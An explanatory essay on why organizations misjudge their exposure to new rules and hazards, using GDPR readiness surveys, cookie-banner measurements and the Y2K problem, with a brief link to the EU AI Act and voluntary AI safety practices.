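# Why organizations underestimate their exposure to new risk rules, and what this implies for voluntary AI safety practices

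## What does it mean for a firm to underestimate its exposure to a rule?

McGuireWoods' *The Door Opens for Astronomical Damages Under BIPA* (2023) summarizes a lawsuit alleging that the American hamburger chain White Castle had employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs from 2004 onward, but began asking for their consent only in 2018, ten years after Illinois passed a law requiring it. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan without consent is a separate claim. *Each Scan an Accrual*, by the lawyers Jaworski and Herman, reports that White Castle estimated the ruling could make it liable for up to $17 billion.

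Exposure is how much an organization stands to lose from a rule or a hazard. It depends on whether the rule or hazard applies to the organization, how far the organization falls short, and the consequences of falling short. Governments keep adding rules on personal data, network security and, lately, artificial intelligence. Some organizations underestimate their exposure to these rules because they learn late that a rule applies to them or are less prepared than they thought. Others know their exposure but lack the money to act, or are waiting to see whether the rule survives. The difference matters for AI because many safety practices are voluntary, and a company that sees no exposure has little reason to adopt them.

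The White Castle allegations show how large an exposure can grow, but not what anyone at the company believed between 2008 and 2018. Managers may never have heard of the Biometric Information Privacy Act. Or they may have known about it and assumed that the outside vendor running the fingerprint reader was responsible for complying, that the company's existing paperwork was good enough, or that nobody would sue.

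Each of those guesses concerns a different step. A firm has to know that the rule exists, see that the rule applies to it, know how far it falls short, and judge how likely and how large the consequences are. Mistakes at these steps fall into three kinds:

- A scope error is a wrong belief about whether the rule applies to the organization. A firm that has never heard of the rule makes this error by default.
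- A gap error is a wrong belief about how far the organization already meets the rule.
- A consequence error is a wrong belief about the chance or size of a penalty or of harm.

Researchers on regulation make similar distinctions. In *Compliance*, a 2017 chapter that builds on a checklist from the Dutch Ministry of Justice, Parker and Nielsen propose 14 questions to ask about any group of firms facing a rule. Separate questions cover whether the firms know the rule, whether they have the capacity to comply, how likely inspection and detection are, and how severe a sanction would be. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026), a statistical framework for monitoring compliance, likewise uses separate variables for whether a rule applies to an entity and whether the entity complies.

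Practical guidance often skips the step of working out whether a rule applies to a firm. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) complain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that a checklist of legal duties can be written as if the hardest part were already done. A firm must first work out which AI systems it has, what role it plays in each and where the results end up. A credit score that an African company produces and a European lender relies on may fall under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. A fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only at home may well not.

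### Putting the steps together

In their survey *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use the standard economic measure of a penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. A firm facing a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection has an expected fine of $1,000, so it will buy a $700 precaution that avoids the fine. Polinsky and Shavell add that people act on the probability they perceive, not the actual one. If the same firm underestimates the chance of detection at 10%, it expects to lose only $400 and won't buy the precaution.

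Their basic model takes for granted that the firm knows it is breaking a rule. With a new rule, two earlier uncertainties come in, and the penalty part of exposure becomes:

Expected cost = P(rule applies) × P(falls short, if it applies) × P(detected, if it falls short) × cost if detected

P stands for probability. A rule either applies to a firm or does not, so the "true" value of the first term is the probability a well-informed outsider would assign after looking at the firm's facts. The last term covers everything that follows detection, including the fine, damages, legal fees, and rushed repair work.

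The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Rule applies | Falls short | Detected | Cost if detected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | €200,000 | €6,300 |
| Firm A believes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | €200,000 | €900 |
| Firm B believes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | €200,000 | €6,300 |

Firm A underestimates its expected cost sevenfold, although it is exactly right about inspectors and fines. It makes a scope error and a gap error, and the two multiply. With only the scope error it would expect a cost of €2,100, and with only the gap error €2,700. If closing the gap costs €3,000, the work is worth doing on the true values, but Firm A will turn it down.

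Firm B makes the same two errors and also believes that detection is seven times as likely as it is. These mistakes cancel out, so its total is correct, and a survey of expected losses alone would not reveal them. But if Firm B learned only the true likelihood of detection, its estimate would drop to €900. Evidence about a firm's overall level of worry therefore cannot show which of its beliefs are sound, and correcting one belief can make the total less accurate.

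A firm that has never heard of a rule in effect treats its chance of being penalized under it as zero, so raising the fine does not change its estimate of its exposure.

The formula is crude in places. It treats compliance as yes-or-no, although most firms meet some requirements and miss others. It also reflects only the average loss, and a small company that a €200,000 bill would bankrupt has good reason to worry about more than €6,300. Finally, it covers only the penalty. Okoro and Radeljić count three kinds of exposure besides direct legal liability: demands that customers write into contracts, loss of access to a market, and trouble with supervisors or reputation. For example, a supplier outside the AI Act's reach can still lose a European client because it lacks the right documents.

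A firm's exposure also includes its share of the harm from the hazard itself, added to the expected penalty. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The first term of the formula should not be applied to the firm's share of that harm, because a company whose customer files are stolen bears the cost of the theft whether or not any regulator has jurisdiction over it.

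### Underestimated compared with what?

A firm that expects a new rule to cost it almost nothing may be right. Showing that it underestimates its exposure requires a benchmark, an outside fact to check the belief against. Readiness surveys, in which organizations report how well prepared they are for a coming rule or hazard, usually record only the belief.

Benchmarks are also imperfect. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* assumes that nobody can observe compliance directly, so it must be inferred from noisy signals, and whether a signal is missing may depend on whether the firm complies. Some benchmarks still deserve more trust than others, mainly because they rely less on what the firm reports about itself.

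The weakest check is a set of follow-up questions in the same survey. When Veritas (2017) asked companies about the EU's data protection law, 31% said they already conformed to its key requirements, and only 2% appeared to after answering questions about specific provisions. The answers are inconsistent, but both come from the same person, who may be badly informed both times or eager to look good. Tax research gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports. *Tax compliance inventory TAX-I* (Kirchler and Wahl, 2010) cites a 1988 comparison that showed negligible agreement between people's own reports of tax evasion and officials' findings.

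If a law requires every firm in its scope to register, researchers can compare the number that register with the number that should. Plate's *Douglas Adams would love NIS2* gives about 11,500 registrations around the March 2026 deadline of Germany's new cybersecurity law, while heise's *The clock is ticking* (2026) puts the number of organizations required to register at about 29,000. The registration count is solid, but the total is an estimate, and a firm missing from the register may be late, may be refusing to register, or may not know that it has to.

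Measured behaviour is better evidence because researchers don't have to ask a firm what it has done. They can check whether its servers still run flawed software or whether its website shows a legally required notice, but they see only what is visible from outside. An outside auditor can look inside the firm and check requirements one by one, which makes audits the best routine test for a gap error. But auditors check only a selection of records, and Parker and Nielsen warn that some violations are hard for an inspector to spot and some records are easy to falsify. Auditors also don't usually visit a random sample of firms.

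Later outcomes, meaning the fines, lawsuits, breaches and breakdowns that occurred, rank highest because they are the costs that exposure refers to. But they are reliable evidence only across a large number of firms. With the true values in the example above, about 97 firms in 100 would never pay anything, so nearly every Firm A would feel vindicated.

Judging a firm's estimate by the outcome also risks hindsight bias. Midpage's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023) records White Castle's argument that only the first scan of each employee's finger counted. The company lost by four votes to three. A careful lawyer in 2015 could have put its liability at a small fraction of $17 billion. A fair test compares what the firm believed with what the evidence supported at the time.

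A benchmark also has to fit the error being measured. A registration count is evidence about scope, but not about gaps in compliance. An audit can show that a firm falls short without showing whether the firm has misjudged its chance of a fine. None of the five benchmarks alone shows what a firm believes, so somebody also has to have asked the firm or found its internal papers.

### Firms that do nothing for other reasons

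Low compliance alone is poor evidence that firms have misjudged their exposure. *Explaining regulatory non-compliance*, a Dutch study of two regulatory laws, used a randomized response procedure, in which chance partly determines each answer so that no single answer reveals whether a respondent broke the law. Self-reported compliance varied with the benefits of breaking the law, social norms and deterrence, but knowledge of the rules explained none of the variation. Two laws are too few to support a broad conclusion, and firms are probably more likely to be ignorant of a new rule than a familiar one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every violation as a mistake, since some firms know the rule and break it after weighing the consequences.

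Other firms know the rule applies to them but lack the means to follow it. A small manufacturer whose owner says "this covers us, we don't comply, and I have nobody to put on it" has made neither a scope error nor a gap error, so a campaign to raise awareness would not help it. But a shortage of staff can also cause misjudgment. Parker and Nielsen's question about capacity covers whether firms have the money, time and expertise to learn of their obligations, as well as to meet them. Misjudgment differs from incapacity in that the firm's belief is wrong. Whether the mistake has psychological causes or comes from the way the organization handles information is a separate question.

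Some firms decide to wait, and sometimes they benefit. The AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in employment and credit scoring. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The delay was meant to allow time to put the necessary standards and support measures in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Companies that had finished early had prepared without those standards, for a deadline that no longer applied.

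Whether a company that waited was right about its exposure depends on why it waited. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the European Commission published its package of changes on 19 November 2025. A firm that slowed down after that date could cite a public reason. A firm that had never looked into the rule did just as well, by luck. An inspector visiting both in August 2026 would have found the same lack of compliance records. Telling a decision from an oversight requires evidence of the firm's reasoning at the time, such as a dated memo or an answer to a survey question about scope.

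Delaying preparation for the entire Act would still have been a mistake, because the same amendment added bans, including one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the bans' starting date as 2 December 2026. Even specialists struggle to keep track of these changes. Okoro and Radeljić, writing to help companies prepare, still list requirements for high-risk systems among those that began to apply in August 2026.

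### Rules, hazards and the roles in AI law

A rule is a requirement that a government makes and backs with penalties. Kitching, writing on regulation and small businesses, uses a similar definition, which excludes self-regulation and voluntary schemes unless state power ultimately backs them. A hazard, by contrast, can do damage even where no law applies. The year 2000 problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits might misread the new century, was primarily a hazard, and so is an unpatched software flaw.

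The same three errors apply to hazards, with small changes. A scope error becomes a wrong belief about whether the company runs the affected software, a gap error a wrong belief about whether its staff have fixed it, and a consequence error a wrong belief about how likely and how costly a failure or attack would be. The case for waiting on politicians does not carry over, because parliaments can postpone a rule but could not postpone the date that triggered the Y2K bug, 1 January 2000.

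Companies face both rules and hazards from AI, and which rules apply depends on their role. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its professional work. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the full definitions, and the Austrian regulator RTR notes that one organization can hold several roles at once.

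A firm's role under a rule can also change. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties: putting its own name on such a system, substantially modifying one, or changing an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. A company that buys a general chatbot to draft emails and later uses it to rank job applicants may have become a provider in the third way without its lawyers knowing.

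"Downstream adopter" is a broader term that does not come from the Act. It means any organization that uses or builds on AI made by others, whether or not a law covers it. An adopter that no law covers is right to put the chance of a penalty at zero. It may still have a voluntary standard to consider, which is a published set of practices that no law requires it to follow. Its reasons for adopting one will have to come from the hazard, its customers or the prospect of a later rule.

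## What did the GDPR readiness surveys show?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is a good first test of these errors because software vendors, consultants, trade bodies and the British government surveyed firms about it before it applied, and researchers have since measured what websites do. The law requires an organization to have a valid legal reason, such as consent, for each use of personal data, and gives it 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk. People can ask for a copy of their data or demand its deletion. After a two-year transition, the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 for any organization, inside or outside the EU, that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

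### Overconfident and afraid

In February and March 2017, more than a year before the GDPR deadline, the research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 900 business decision makers for Veritas, which sells data-management software. The interviewees worked in eight countries, including the United States and South Korea, for organizations with at least 1,000 employees and some business in the EU. Almost all of these organizations would fall under the GDPR, so the answers are evidence about gap errors rather than scope errors.

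These interviews produced the contrast between the 31% who said they already conformed and the 2% who appeared to after follow-up questions. Among the firms that claimed to conform:

- 61% said it was difficult to identify and report a breach within 72 hours.
- 50% said former employees could still get into internal data.
- 49% thought their cloud provider alone was responsible for the compliance of data in the cloud.
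- 48% did not have full visibility over incidents in which personal data was lost.
- 18% could not purge or modify personal data.
- 13% could not search their data for references to a particular person.

The cloud answer is the clearest mistake because it gets the law wrong. A company that stores customer data with a provider must itself make sure that the provider offers sufficient guarantees. In the other answers, companies admitted weaknesses, some of which don't rule out compliance. For example, a company that finds the 72-hour limit difficult may still meet it.

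The 2% also depends on how strictly Veritas marked the answers, and its release gives no pass mark. Suppose a firm had to be free of all six problems, and that having one problem made a firm no more likely to have another. The share of claimants that passed would be:

0.39 × 0.50 × 0.51 × 0.52 × 0.82 × 0.87 ≈ 0.04

Only about 4% of firms would pass, although no more than 61% failed any single question. In reality, the problems probably cluster in the same firms, which would raise the pass rate. Still, when firms must meet every requirement on a long checklist, the pass rate will be near zero even if most firms meet most of the requirements.

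Press reports disagree about which firms the 2% is a share of. The text of Help Net Security's *Only 2% of “GDPR-ready” organizations are actually compliant* gives it as a share of everyone polled, while DataIQ's *Only 2% of firms are GDPR compliant, claims global study* gives it as a share of the firms that claimed to comply. Veritas's own subheading supports DataIQ's reading, but the text below it fits either. If the 2% refers to all 900 respondents, 18 firms complied, and about 6% of the 279 that claimed to comply were right. If it refers only to those 279, just five or six firms complied.

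Help Net Security also reports that 9% of the British firms that thought they were prepared actually were, which supports the first reading. If Vanson Bourne spread its interviews evenly over the eight countries and British firms were about as confident as the rest, that 9% is roughly three firms. Three is a normal share for one country in eight if 18 firms were prepared overall, as on the first reading, but would be odd if only five or six were. This doesn't settle the matter, but on both readings the follow-up answers contradicted more than nine in ten of the firms that claimed to be prepared.

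In April 2017, three months before it published the 2% figure, Veritas reported nearly the opposite from the same interviews: 47% of organizations had major doubts about meeting the deadline, 86% worried that failing to comply could seriously harm their business, and nearly 20% feared it could put them out of business.

Much of this alarm comes from how Veritas worded its question. It asked respondents what concerned them "the most" about the potential fallout from not complying, and offered a list of answers. Six named a harm, including layoffs (21%), lost customers (19%) and going out of business (18%). The six add up to exactly 86%, so the headline figure appears to count everyone who picked any harm. The 18% is a poor measure of how many firms expected to fail, because someone who thought a ruinous fine very unlikely could still have picked going out of business as the worst item on the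 list.

The 47% who doubted they would meet the deadline and the 31% who claimed to conform can be different respondents, so those two results are easier to reconcile. A third release, Veritas' *71 Percent of Organizations Plan Bold Steps in Creating a Culture* (2017), is harder to reconcile with the 31%, because 91% of the same respondents admitted that their organization lacked a culture of good data governance or GDPR compliance. Since 31% and 91% add up to 122%, at least 22% of respondents, or about seven in ten of those who claimed to conform, must have given both answers.

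Veritas had something to sell with each release. The April release advised firms to seek an advisory service, the July release announced new products for the same day, and the December release promoted a tool for tagging sensitive data. Veritas' blog post *Top GDPR concern* recommended the company's own readiness assessment to the 47% with doubts. Both frightened and overconfident firms are good prospects for a vendor of compliance software. These commercial interests do not make the answers false, but Veritas chose the questions, how to score the answers and which results to put in a headline.

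### Who had heard of the law?

The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (2018) asked British businesses a simpler question, whether they had heard of the GDPR before the interview. The UK government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which did not sell compliance software, commissioned the survey, and the pollster Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,519 businesses between October and December 2017.

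About six months before the deadline, 38% of firms were aware of the GDPR. Awareness rose with size, from 31% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 80% of those with 250 or more, and varied by sector, from 25% in construction to 79% in finance and insurance. A small builder holds less personal data than an insurer and has less to lose, but the GDPR has no general exemption for small firms.

Only 27% of the businesses that knew of the GDPR had changed anything in response. Including those that had not heard of it, the share works out at about 10% of all businesses and 44% of large ones. The DCMS results are much better evidence about the ordinary company than Veritas's, because DCMS weighted its sample to represent British businesses (excluding sole traders and farming), while Veritas interviewed only large ones.

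Scope errors were therefore very common in late 2017. A year later, however, 88% of firms with fewer than 50 staff had heard of the GDPR (Ipsos MORI, 2019). The same survey found that relatively few of them knew about the possible fines or the duty to report breaches to the regulator.

More businesses were also acting on the GDPR. Action Fraud's *Businesses and charities urged to take action to prevent cyber attacks* reports that 30% of businesses in the government's 2019 survey had changed their cyber security policies or processes because of it, compared with about 5% in the 2017 interviews. Most of the firms that acted did so around or after the deadline.

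Companies with technical expertise did not always pay attention early either. *Jedes fünfte IT-Unternehmen ignoriert bislang Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2017), a release from the German digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, reports that 19% of IT and digital companies said in June 2017 that they had not looked at the GDPR at all.

### What did "compliant" mean?

Surveys near the deadline found anything from 15% to 78% of firms ready, largely because they counted different things as ready. Bitkom's *3 von 4 Unternehmen verfehlen die Frist der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2018) ("three in four companies will miss the GDPR deadline") illustrates this best. Bitkom asked 505 people responsible for data protection in German companies how far they would have got by 25 May. Of these, 24% expected to comply fully, 32% largely and 33% partly. The share of firms counted as ready is therefore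 24% if only full compliance counts, 56% if large compliance also counts, and 89% if partial compliance does too. Bitkom based its headline on the lowest figure while asking regulators to be lenient with its members.

The consulting firm Deloitte found that only 15% of organizations expected to be fully compliant by May 2018. Most were aiming for a "risk-based, defensible position" instead. An auditor would find gaps in such a firm's compliance, but the firm would not have misjudged anything, because it chose which gaps to leave open.

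Capgemini, another consulting firm, produced both the highest and the lowest figure from a single survey. It questioned 1,000 executives in eight countries in March and April 2018 for *Seizing the GDPR Advantage* (2018). The press release, *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018), said that 85% would not be ready on time. A year later, Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy* (2019) cited the same survey as showing that 78% had expected to be compliant by the deadline.

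| Survey | What counted as ready | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capgemini, 2018 answers as cited in 2019 | Expected to be compliant by the deadline | 78% |
| Bitkom, published May 2018 | Would comply fully or largely by the deadline | 56% |
| Capgemini, March–April 2018 | Already completely or largely compliant | about 50% |
| Bitkom, published May 2018 | Would comply fully by the deadline | 24% |
| Deloitte, before the deadline | Expected to comply fully by May 2018 | 15% |
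| Capgemini, March–April 2018 | Would be completely ready within three months | 15% |

Some of the vagueness was in the law itself. Before the deadline, Bitkom complained that the GDPR was vague in many places and that companies lacked guidance on how to apply it. The share of German firms troubled by legal uncertainty rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2018, perhaps because they noticed the open questions only once they started work. In *GDPR, où en êtes-vous ?* (2017), a poll in France by the law firm Bird & Bird, 70% of respondents called the law unclear and 97% said they were not ready. Only a few months earlier, 31% of Veritas's respondents had said they already conformed. Large groups dominated both samples, so company size does not explain the difference. No regulator had enforced the law in early 2017, so a manager who claimed to conform was partly guessing what regulators would later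 demand.

The respondent's job also matters. In September 2019 Capgemini reported that 28% of organizations considered themselves compliant. That same month, IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) reported that 9% of 370 privacy professionals in the EU and the United States said their organizations were fully compliant. Capgemini had surveyed a wider group that included IT executives. The difference between "compliant" and "fully compliant" probably explains part of the gap, but people who handle data protection every day are also more likely to know what is still missing.

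### Before and after the deadline

Capgemini presented its two surveys as proof that companies had vastly overestimated their readiness. In 2018, 78% expected to comply, but in June 2019 only 28% said they did, with another 30% "close to" compliance. The 78% is too high a starting point because it counts everyone except the 22% who expected to be only partly compliant at the deadline. It therefore seems to include another 28% who said they were lagging behind but working hard to be ready in time, which expresses a hope of complying more than an expectation.

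A different question from the 2018 survey allows a fairer comparison. Capgemini asked how much longer each organization would take to be completely ready:

| Time still needed, from March–April 2018 | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 15% |
| 3–6 months | 29% |
| 6–9 months | 31% |
| 9–12 months | 17% |
| More than 12 months | 9% |

Based on these answers, about nine in ten organizations should have been completely ready by April 2019. Two months later, only 28% called themselves compliant, or 58% including the "close to" group. So most of these companies knew in 2018 that they fell short, but badly misjudged how long the remaining work would take.

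The comparison has weaknesses. Capgemini did not follow the same companies, and its second sample added firms from Norway and India. Respondents assessed themselves both times, and by 2019 they may have held themselves to a stricter standard. That would mean they had made a gap error in 2018 if they had since discovered requirements that the law had always contained, but not if regulators had read new requirements into the law in the meantime.

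Capgemini's surveys also give some evidence of consequence errors. In 2018, 71% of executives thought consumers would take no significant action over data privacy, but only 43% of consumers said they would do nothing if a company failed to protect their data. People often say they will act and then don't, so this gap is weak evidence on its own. But by June 2019, 90% of the organizations had received queries from people about their data, and 13% had received more than 5,000.

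### What websites actually did

The easiest part of GDPR compliance to measure from outside is the cookie banner, the notice that asks a website's visitors for permission to track them. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the French data protection regulator CNIL, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. They checked whether sites that used tracking cookies had a banner with a clear way to reject them. This is required because consent counts as freely given only if refusing is as easy as accepting.

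The compliance rate on this test rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, so about seven in ten sites still failed six years after the deadline. The true failure rate was probably higher, because the team's software overlooks about a third of the banners that lack a reject button. The software also detected only about half of all banners, but the ones it missed came from many different suppliers, so the upward trend is probably real.

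Tests that cover more requirements give lower scores, as Veritas's checklist did. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined web forms, such as those for newsletters and product demonstrations, on 5,823 websites. Their software found at least one violation on 94.1% of the forms that needed consent. Typical violations were a single checkbox covering both the privacy policy and marketing emails, and missing information on how to withdraw consent. Some violations are minor, and the 94.1% includes forms with only one.

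Neither team asked website owners what they believed, so a missing reject button may reflect a mistake or a deliberate choice to keep advertising income. Dimova and colleagues found higher compliance in countries where regulators gave more guidance and took stronger action. This could be because owners weighed the chance of a fine, or because they did not understand the rule until a regulator explained it.

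There is better reason to suspect misplaced trust in suppliers. Many owners get their banner from a specialist company, and the products differ greatly. Dimova and colleagues found a reject button on 55.16% of pages that used Cookiebot and on 13.39% of those that used Cookies Consent. An owner who assumed that the supplier of a popular banner had ensured it complied with the law would often have been wrong. Half of the confident firms in Veritas's survey made a similar assumption about their cloud providers.

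Changes in how regulators read the law also affect these measurements. In December 2021 CNIL penalized Google and Meta because their banners did not offer a "reject" button on the same layer as "accept". Google then changed its banner across the EU. It would be harsh to expect a shop owner in 2018 to have foreseen that reading, so the 2.94% exaggerates how many owners were careless at the start. By 2024 owners had much less excuse. Li and colleagues put total GDPR fines at about €5.88 billion by January 2025, so owners could not reasonably believe that regulators never punished anyone.

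### Which findings hold up?

The best-supported finding, from a British government survey, is that most businesses in the country had not heard of the GDPR six months before it applied to them. The sample was representative and the question was hard to misread. However, the result covers only one country and does not measure how many firms had heard of the GDPR but wrongly thought it did not apply to them.

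The evidence also supports the claim that large firms overestimated their compliance, but not the 2% figure. In the same interviews, 49% of the firms that declared themselves compliant held their cloud provider solely responsible. This figure is more reliable because it concerns a plain error of law and doesn't depend on a threshold for compliance. Capgemini's timetable also suggests that firms overestimated their compliance. The size of the overestimate is unknown because none of these surveys compared a company's claim with an audit of the same company.

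## Did businesses underestimate the year 2000 computer problem?

The year 2000 (Y2K) problem was a hazard rather than a rule, but it comes closer than the GDPR surveys to testing whether businesses underestimate their exposure. Pollsters asked small American firms about the problem beforehand, and officials collected reports of what broke.

The fault began as a way to save money. Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the machines and programs before it mattered, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999. A program that stores the birth year 1965 as 65 works out a person's age by subtraction:

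In 1999: 99 − 65 = 34

In 2000: 00 − 65 = −65

The program might crash on a negative age, or it might drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner of 65. The Senate committee thought a silent error like this was worse than a crash, because staff notice and repair a crash but may keep trusting wrong figures and passing them to other firms' systems.

### What small firms planned to do

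The best evidence of what owners believed comes from two Gallup surveys for the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), an American association of small firms. In late April 1998 Gallup telephoned 500 employers with 1 to 99 employees and weighted their answers to represent all small employers. The NFIB's researcher, William Dennis, reported the results in the Senate committee's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). He found that 82% of firms had computers or other equipment that might contain the fault, and that 81% of owners knew of the problem, about twice the share of British businesses that had heard of the GDPR six months before its deadline. But 70% of the owners who knew of the problem thought it was "not very serious" or "not at all serious" for their own business.

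Gallup also asked the aware owners what they intended to do:

| Answer, April 1998 | Share of aware owners |
|---|---|
| Had acted or were acting | 23% |
| Planned to act before 2000 | 27% |
| Had not acted and had no plans to | 24% |
| Thought it not serious enough to worry about | 22% |
| Didn't know | 4% |

Washington State University reported that half of the small and midsize firms aware of the problem intended to do nothing, citing a mid-1998 Wells Fargo survey. That was probably this survey, since Wells Fargo, a bank, paid for it. The table shows 46%, or half if the undecided are included.

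Dennis planned a second round for late October and early November 1998. By then activity had roughly doubled. Bankers' Hotline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* (1999) reported that 40% of small employers with possible exposure had acted and 19% planned to. Almost a third had no plans to assess their risk, and 5% did not know there might be a problem.

Many of the inactive owners had some reason to relax. In ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril*, Dennis notes that 89% of small firms had critical software less than two years old. Small firms were replacing their programs in time, as the early programmers had expected, while some large companies still ran decades-old code. But new software could still contain the fault. In the April survey, 55% of the firms with computers used some custom-made programs, which experts thought more likely to contain it than standard packages.

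A state survey in early 1999 found the same division. Washington State University asked 805 small and midsize businesses whether they were taking measures against the problem; 52% said yes and 48% said no. Most (56%) did not know whether their suppliers had dealt with it.

Later in 1999, a survey by the software company Sage found much more progress. Nevada Business reported that 55% of Sage's respondents had already fixed the problem and another 38% were working on it. Some of the improvement must be real, since firms had more time to prepare. But Sage interviewed people in charge of information technology, and many small firms have no such person. The small businesses in its survey were also setting aside an average of $16,600 for the work, whereas more than two-thirds of the firms that had acted by April 1998 had spent less than $5,000. Sage therefore probably reached larger or more computerized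 firms than Gallup did.

### Where the warning about 750,000 firms came from

Nevada Business contrasted Sage's figures with a warning from Congress that 750,000 small businesses risked a temporary shutdown or significant losses. The number seems to go back to a hypothetical question in the first Gallup survey. Gallup asked exposed employers what share of their sales or production they would lose while their computers and automated equipment were down. Seven percent answered 91–100%, and another 8% answered 71–90%. Dennis applied these shares to an estimated 4.75 million exposed small employers:

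0.07 × 4.75 million ≈ 330,000 firms shut down

0.08 × 4.75 million = 380,000 firms crippled

Together these total about 710,000 firms. Robert Bennett, the Senate committee's chairman, told a hearing in October 1998 that over 700,000 were at risk.

Dennis called the 330,000 a worst case, because it assumes that the equipment fails in every one of these firms. It also includes firms that were dealing with the problem. Among owners who expected to lose more than 70% of their sales or production, about a quarter had already acted and another 40% planned to. Excluding both groups would cut the total to about 250,000, although these shares come from only 52 respondents. The figure therefore reflects how heavily small firms depended on their computers, but doesn't estimate how likely the computers were to fail.

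### Attempts to make readiness visible

The Senate committee did not trust what companies reported about themselves, and compared self-reporting to "letting students grade their own tests". Bennett also noticed that the witnesses willing to testify were the ones who knew what they were doing, so the hearings made business look better prepared than it was.

Companies' main reasons to keep quiet about Y2K were fear of lawsuits and fear of losing ground to competitors. Some projections of the cost of Y2K litigation reached $1 trillion. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K that they made in good faith. It also eased concerns that firms in the same industry would break antitrust law by sharing information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market,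 required public companies to disclose their Y2K position. It later reminded them that its anti-fraud rules covered these disclosures, and it took action against brokers that failed to report.

Even under the rules, it was hard to tell which companies were ready. Four months after the act passed, the committee still found disclosure poor, with few exceptions. According to Nevada Business, the rating firm Weiss found that many of the country's 1,000 largest companies gave investors only partial figures for their Y2K costs, or none. The drug company Merck was among those that had published neither their spending nor their budget, but it was not neglecting the problem. Its chief information officer had described to the Senate a worldwide effort to list the company's systems, judge which ones mattered and test them.

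The disclosure act probably did more to spread repairs. According to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), nearly every business with a website linked to a statement on Y2K by the end of 1999. A computer industry spokesman told Congress that companies and countries that started late had saved a great deal of work by learning from others' experience. It is hard to tell how much of this sharing the act caused, because the approaching date gave everyone a reason to share anyway.

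Most small firms have no publicly traded shares, so the SEC's rules did not apply to them. Their large customers sent them questionnaires instead. Dennis reported that most of the questionnaires were answered inaccurately or never returned.

### What broke

Before 2000, the research firm Gartner predicted that 15% of companies in the United States, and 30% to 50% worldwide, would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning one likely to interrupt business. It expected a typical failure to last at least three days.

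On 29 February 2000 the Senate committee reported hundreds of problems since the New Year. Firms and agencies had corrected most of them quickly, and none had caused serious disruption. A Godiva chocolate store in New York lost all its systems, including the cash registers, for up to three hours. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900. A bank fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.

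The true number of failures was certainly higher, because companies had no reason to publicize problems they had fixed. The committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. In surveys taken before the New Year, more than 70% of companies said that they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard of almost none. These unreported failures make it impossible to check Gartner's 15% exactly, but customers would have noticed if hundreds of thousands of businesses had closed.

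Experts most clearly overestimated the failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as lifts and production lines. In late 1998 and early 1999 they projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs cannot explain the lower figure, because it came from testing the chips before 2000 began.

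### Did the repairs prevent the damage?

The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, held that the repairs had averted significant disruption. Both had helped to lead the campaign they were judging.

The economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin had said much the same in public in 1999, and so also had a forecast to defend.

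Places that did little to prepare for the year 2000 problem came through almost as well as those that did more. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Unprepared small firms and schools also reopened in January with few problems or none.

Quiggin also argued that 1999 had already provided a test. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates early. Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin reasoned that since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is suggestive, but it relies on Gartner's guess about timing. It is also better evidence about accounting systems than about equipment that would not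 have to handle the new date until January 1, 2000.

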